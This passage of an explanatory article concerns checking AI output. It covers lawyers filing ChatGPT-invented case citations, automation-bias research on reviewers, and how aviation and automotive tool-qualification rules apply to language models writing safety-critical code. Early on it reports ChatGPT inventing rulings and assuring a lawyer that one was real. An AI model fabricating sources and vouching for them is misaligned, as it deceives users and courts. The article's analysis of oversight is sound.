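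Many lawyers have not even looked up the rulings that AI gave them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, lawyers submitted a brief citing six rulings that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a ruling was real, and ChatGPT had answered that it was. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine in 2023. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-invented material. By the end of 2025, it had more than 500 cases. The list includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem, so it can't show how many invented citations went unnoticed.

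In at least one case, invented citations got past a judge as well as a lawyer. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, the trial court issued an order that relied on two rulings that do not exist. In June 2025, the state's Court of Appeals set the order aside and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500. The appeals court suspected that AI had produced the citations but did not establish it. The other side's lawyer, the judge or a clerk could have caught the invented citations by looking them up before the order took effect.

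### Why people accept too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research that distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor sends out the outdated vaccination guidance. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't point it out.

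*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) shows how omissions can arise. 29 professional developers reviewed programs, sometimes starting from an AI's review. When they had the AI's review, they concentrated on the places it mentioned instead of searching the rest of the code. They found more minor problems, but they didn't find more of the serious ones or save any time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

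A good record also makes checking feel less worthwhile. Suppose each check takes 10 minutes and finds 60% of the errors. If 20% of the outputs are wrong, the reviewer finds one error for every 83 minutes of work. If only 1% are wrong, finding one takes almost 28 hours. Someone who has checked for weeks without finding anything will start to skim, even if the few remaining errors are serious. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

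*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks from their own field, and the other studies that used such experts found only weak effects. This suggests that knowledge and a stake in the task help, but the doctors in Biro's simulation had the knowledge and still missed most of the errors.

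### Measures that improve detection

Feedback on missed errors seems to help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they began the other three. Participants then fixed 51% of the hidden faults, up from 28%. They checked about as often, but more of their checks led them to recognize the fault. Some of the gain may have come from practice.

A recent failure may also make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative. It suggests that a team could occasionally plant known faults in the changes under review and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This would also let the team estimate its miss rate, which it can't do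 from ordinary defect records.

What people check seems to matter more than whether they check. In the same experiment, participants fixed the fault in 26 of the 40 cases where they tested a specific risk, but in only two of the other 31. Better programmers may be more likely to choose specific tests, so this doesn't prove that the tests made the difference. But a reviewer can easily test for specific risks by going through the requirements and trying an input that would break each one.

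Another method is to have people make their own decision before they see the AI's suggestion. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. A doctor could read the patient's message and note the most likely problem before opening the draft, which might have exposed the missed blood clot. However, this takes up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

Explanations are less dependable. According to the same summary, they can make people rely on the AI even more, but they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. For a legal citation, a link to the ruling would meet this condition, unlike a paragraph on why the ruling is relevant.

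Teams can also focus their attention on the changes that could do the most damage. CodeRabbit's chief executive says most of the company's own low-risk changes go out without human review, and recommends that experienced engineers examine changes to payments, access rules and databases. The company has not published defect figures showing how well this works. Someone also has to recognize which changes are risky, and 68% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said reviewers do not consistently know this.

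## How aircraft and car safety standards treat tools whose output is checked

Aircraft and car makers had to decide how far to trust software tools long before language models existed. Their safety standards let them use an unreliable tool if they verify everything it produces. Otherwise, they need evidence that the tool itself is dependable. These rules also apply to a company that wants an AI to write code for an autopilot or a braking system.

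### The rule for aircraft

DO-178C is the main guidance for software on board aircraft, and DO-330 is its companion document on tools. The FAA's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts both as one way to show that software meets American aviation regulations. The European guidance is largely the same.

Qualifying a tool means collecting evidence that it can do a particular job on a particular aircraft project. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) is an informational paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies behind the standards. According to the paper, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output independently of the tool.

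A compiler could put a fault into the machine code that runs on the aircraft, but projects usually don't qualify the compiler because they test the finished software.

*Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) points out that many tool errors don't affect safety. If a code generator crashes, there is no code to install, and if it writes code with syntax errors, the compiler rejects it. The dangerous case is a false acceptance, in which code that does the wrong thing gets past every later step.

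If a tool does need qualification, the amount of evidence depends on its role and on the software level. The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects would be minor. Tool qualification levels (TQL) run from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
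| Checks something, and its verdict also justifies skipping other steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks something and replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. At TQL-5, the user doesn't need evidence about how the tool was built. TQL-5's requirements are lighter because a checking tool can miss a fault but can't put one into the aircraft.

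According to Pothon, a team may be able to leave out some tests if its code generator is qualified, but otherwise it has to do all the testing that DO-178C requires. An unqualified AI that drafts code can therefore save writing time but no testing time.

### The rule for cars

The car standard, ISO 26262, combines two ratings. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* and a guide by Siemens both take them from Part 8 of the standard.

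Tool impact (TI) is about whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into safety-related software or hide one. If this is impossible, the rating is TI1, and otherwise it is TI2. Tool error detection (TD) is about whether the team would prevent or notice the tool's wrong output. The rating is TD1 if the team can have high confidence in this, TD2 if it can have medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases. Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

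| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Tools at TCL2 and TCL3 need qualification, but tools at TCL1 do not. Even a tool that is often wrong can be at TCL1, the highest confidence level. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* explains that it is enough for the user's existing processes to be very likely to catch all the tool's potential errors. Engineers rate each use of a tool separately, so one language model can have different levels for different jobs.

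### One model in several roles

Suppose a controller must disconnect a battery once its temperature has stayed above 60 °C for three seconds in a row. A language model drafts the code but misreads the requirement. Its code counts the total time above 60 °C and never resets the timer when the temperature drops, so two two-second spikes a minute apart would disconnect the battery.

An engineer who writes tests from the requirement could easily include two short spikes, and the code would fail that test. If the model writes the tests too, they may repeat the same misreading and count a disconnect as correct. Or they may cover only one long rise in temperature, which the faulty code handles correctly.

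The next table applies both standards to this controller, assuming its failure could be catastrophic (level A). These are likely classifications, not rulings by a regulator.

| Who does what | DO-178C | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| The model drafts the code, and people do all the required reviews and write the tests | no qualification | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1 |
| The model also drafts the tests, and people check each one against the requirements | no qualification | TI2 and TD1 or TD2, so TCL1 or TCL2 |
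| The model writes the code and the tests, and nobody checks the tests | TQL-1 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 |
| People write the code and tests, but the model replaces the human code review | TQL-5 | TI2 and TD2, so TCL2 |
| The model's review also justifies leaving out some tests | TQL-4 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 |

The biggest change is in the third row. A tool that only writes tests can't put a fault into the aircraft, so it would be at TQL-5. But this model also wrote the code, which was exempt only because somebody verified it independently of the model, and the model's own tests don't count as independent. A human still reviews the code, but Pothon notes that reading source code is rarely enough to establish some required properties, such as a program's longest running time or whether a number can overflow. The exemption therefore no longer applies, and the model is an unverified producer of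 level A software.

The second row applies only if whoever checks the tests compares each expected result with the requirement. They could then notice that the battery should stay connected after two short spikes. If they only confirm that the tests run and pass, they would miss this, and the project would belong in the third row.

### Why the exemption may extend to language models

The exemption has never required a tool to be accurate. Aviation authorities don't expect programmers to write perfect code either, so DO-178C requires other people to review and test it. If those steps are good enough for code written by a tired or inexperienced programmer, they should also catch many of a model's mistakes.

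A common objection is that language models are unpredictable. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the models' probabilistic results don't really fit a qualification process built around predictable tools. This is a strong argument against qualifying a model, because qualification uses past behaviour as evidence about future output.

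It is a much weaker argument against checking what the model has already written, because a finished draft doesn't change while people review and test it. If the team asks the model for a new version, the team has to verify the new code. DO-178C has a similar rule for ordinary code generators. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide to the standard's changes, a developer who switches to another generator or changes its settings should analyse the effects, because the generated code may differ.

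The required tests also avoid a main weakness of AI-written tests, which is that they often expect the wrong result. In aviation, the tests are based on the requirements, so if people write both, a model's misreading of the requirements can't affect the expected results.

### Why it may not

Engineers designed these reviews and tests to catch human mistakes, so the checks may miss a larger share of a model's mistakes. The ISO 26262 rating doesn't require anyone to measure that share. TD1 requires "a high degree of confidence", and a team may base its confidence on years of experience with code written by people.

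A model's errors are also harder to prepare for. According to the FAA guide, developers working under DO-178C should assess their tools' known problems and limitations and deal with those that could affect the aircraft. A compiler's maker can publish a list of bugs and the code that triggers them, so programmers can avoid that code. Nobody can write a comparable list for a language model, because it may handle the same request correctly one time and incorrectly another.

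Reviewers may also become less careful after reading hundreds of good drafts, although aircraft projects have more layers of checking than the experiments on programmers did.

The checks also depend on the requirements being right. The ELISA slides suggest using AI to work out what existing code is meant to do and write requirements for it. If an AI did this for the faulty battery code, it might write that the battery must disconnect after a total of three seconds above 60 °C. The code would meet that requirement and pass any tests based on it. A person would have to compare the requirement with what the battery needs.

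The exemption seems reasonable when a model drafts the code and people write both the requirements and the tests. The aviation rule is safer because the project has to meet every verification objective whether or not it uses AI. The car rule relies more on the team's judgement of its own checks, and teams have little data to base that judgement on when AI writes the code.

### Checking the AI with another tool

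Under the aviation rules, a team can use a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. For level A software, the team could replace a code generator qualified at TQL-1 with an unqualified generator and a checker qualified at TQL-5. Pothon reports that this has worked for simple output such as configuration files. For code generated from design models, projects usually need several checking tools as well as human review.

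A second language model would be a poor checker of the first one's output. The checker must be unlikely to make the same error as the producer, for example because separate people developed it or it uses a different method. Pothon adds that the two tools can't share components such as code libraries. Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and they may share much of their training data.

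Using several unqualified checkers doesn't help under the rules either, which Pothon sums up as *n* × 0 = 0. However, some projects have had two unqualified tools accepted for simple jobs such as comparing files. The Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the subject without reaching a consensus, so these are Pothon's own views.

To qualify a language model as a reviewer, the user must specify which errors it will detect and show that it detects them, even though TQL-5 has only 14 objectives and treats the tool as a black box. For a tool that checks generated code, Pothon expects the demonstration to take a very large number of tests, covering every permitted combination of inputs. The ELISA slides question whether anyone can estimate how often an AI tool raises false alarms or misses errors.

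Proof tools are more promising. An AI could write a program and its proof, as Philipp's agents did, and a qualified tool could check them. If the proof also justified leaving out some tests, the checking tool would need TQL-4 for software at level A or B.

In a 2017 report for NASA, Wagner and Cofer studied a way to reduce the work of qualifying such tools. A model checker, which searches for any way a design could break a rule, would produce a certificate of its proof, and a separate program would check the certificate. The developers would qualify the certificate checker instead of the model checker. An AI could also produce the certificate.

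### What regulators and committees said in 2025 and 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) made the clearest official statement when it applied the existing principle to AI tools in a discussion paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It wrote that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". EASA says an organization that relies on a tool's output for a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

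This covers AI tools in general, including those used in maintenance or training, and it is not a binding rule. The word "may" also allows exceptions. Still, the words "fully and independently" would rule out having one model write both the code and the tests.

According to the ELISA slides, a human has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. This is compatible with EASA's warning that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", because EASA is discussing people who work with AI systems in operation. It wants them to have a realistic role, proper training and a way to override the system, and it notes that they may trust the system too much. The same concern applies to code review, because a person who only approves the result, without carrying out every required check, does not provide the verification that the exemption depends on.

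Regulators and standards bodies are preparing more specific rules for AI tools. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as part of the agency's work for 2024–2027, alongside its general rulemaking on AI. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) describes two standards in preparation. One is ISO 22440, on AI and functional safety, whose draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The other is ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard that was due at the end of 2026. The FAA's 2017 circular has no special rule for AI coding assistants, so its general rule on tools is the natural starting point for them.

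These documents describe rules rather than finished products. EASA's paper gives no example of certified software that an AI helped write, so it provides no evidence of how well the required checks catch an AI's mistakes.

Researchers have begun to design ways of working that fit the standards. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes one for cars. A language model writes code from a description of how events and signals should follow each other, including which signals may go where, the order of the safety steps and how long they may take. Before anyone installs the code, the system checks it against parts of ISO 26262 and a related security standard. These checks could catch code that reads the wrong sensor or reacts too late. They could still accept the faulty battery code, which reads the right sensor and sends the right command but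 counts the seconds wrongly.
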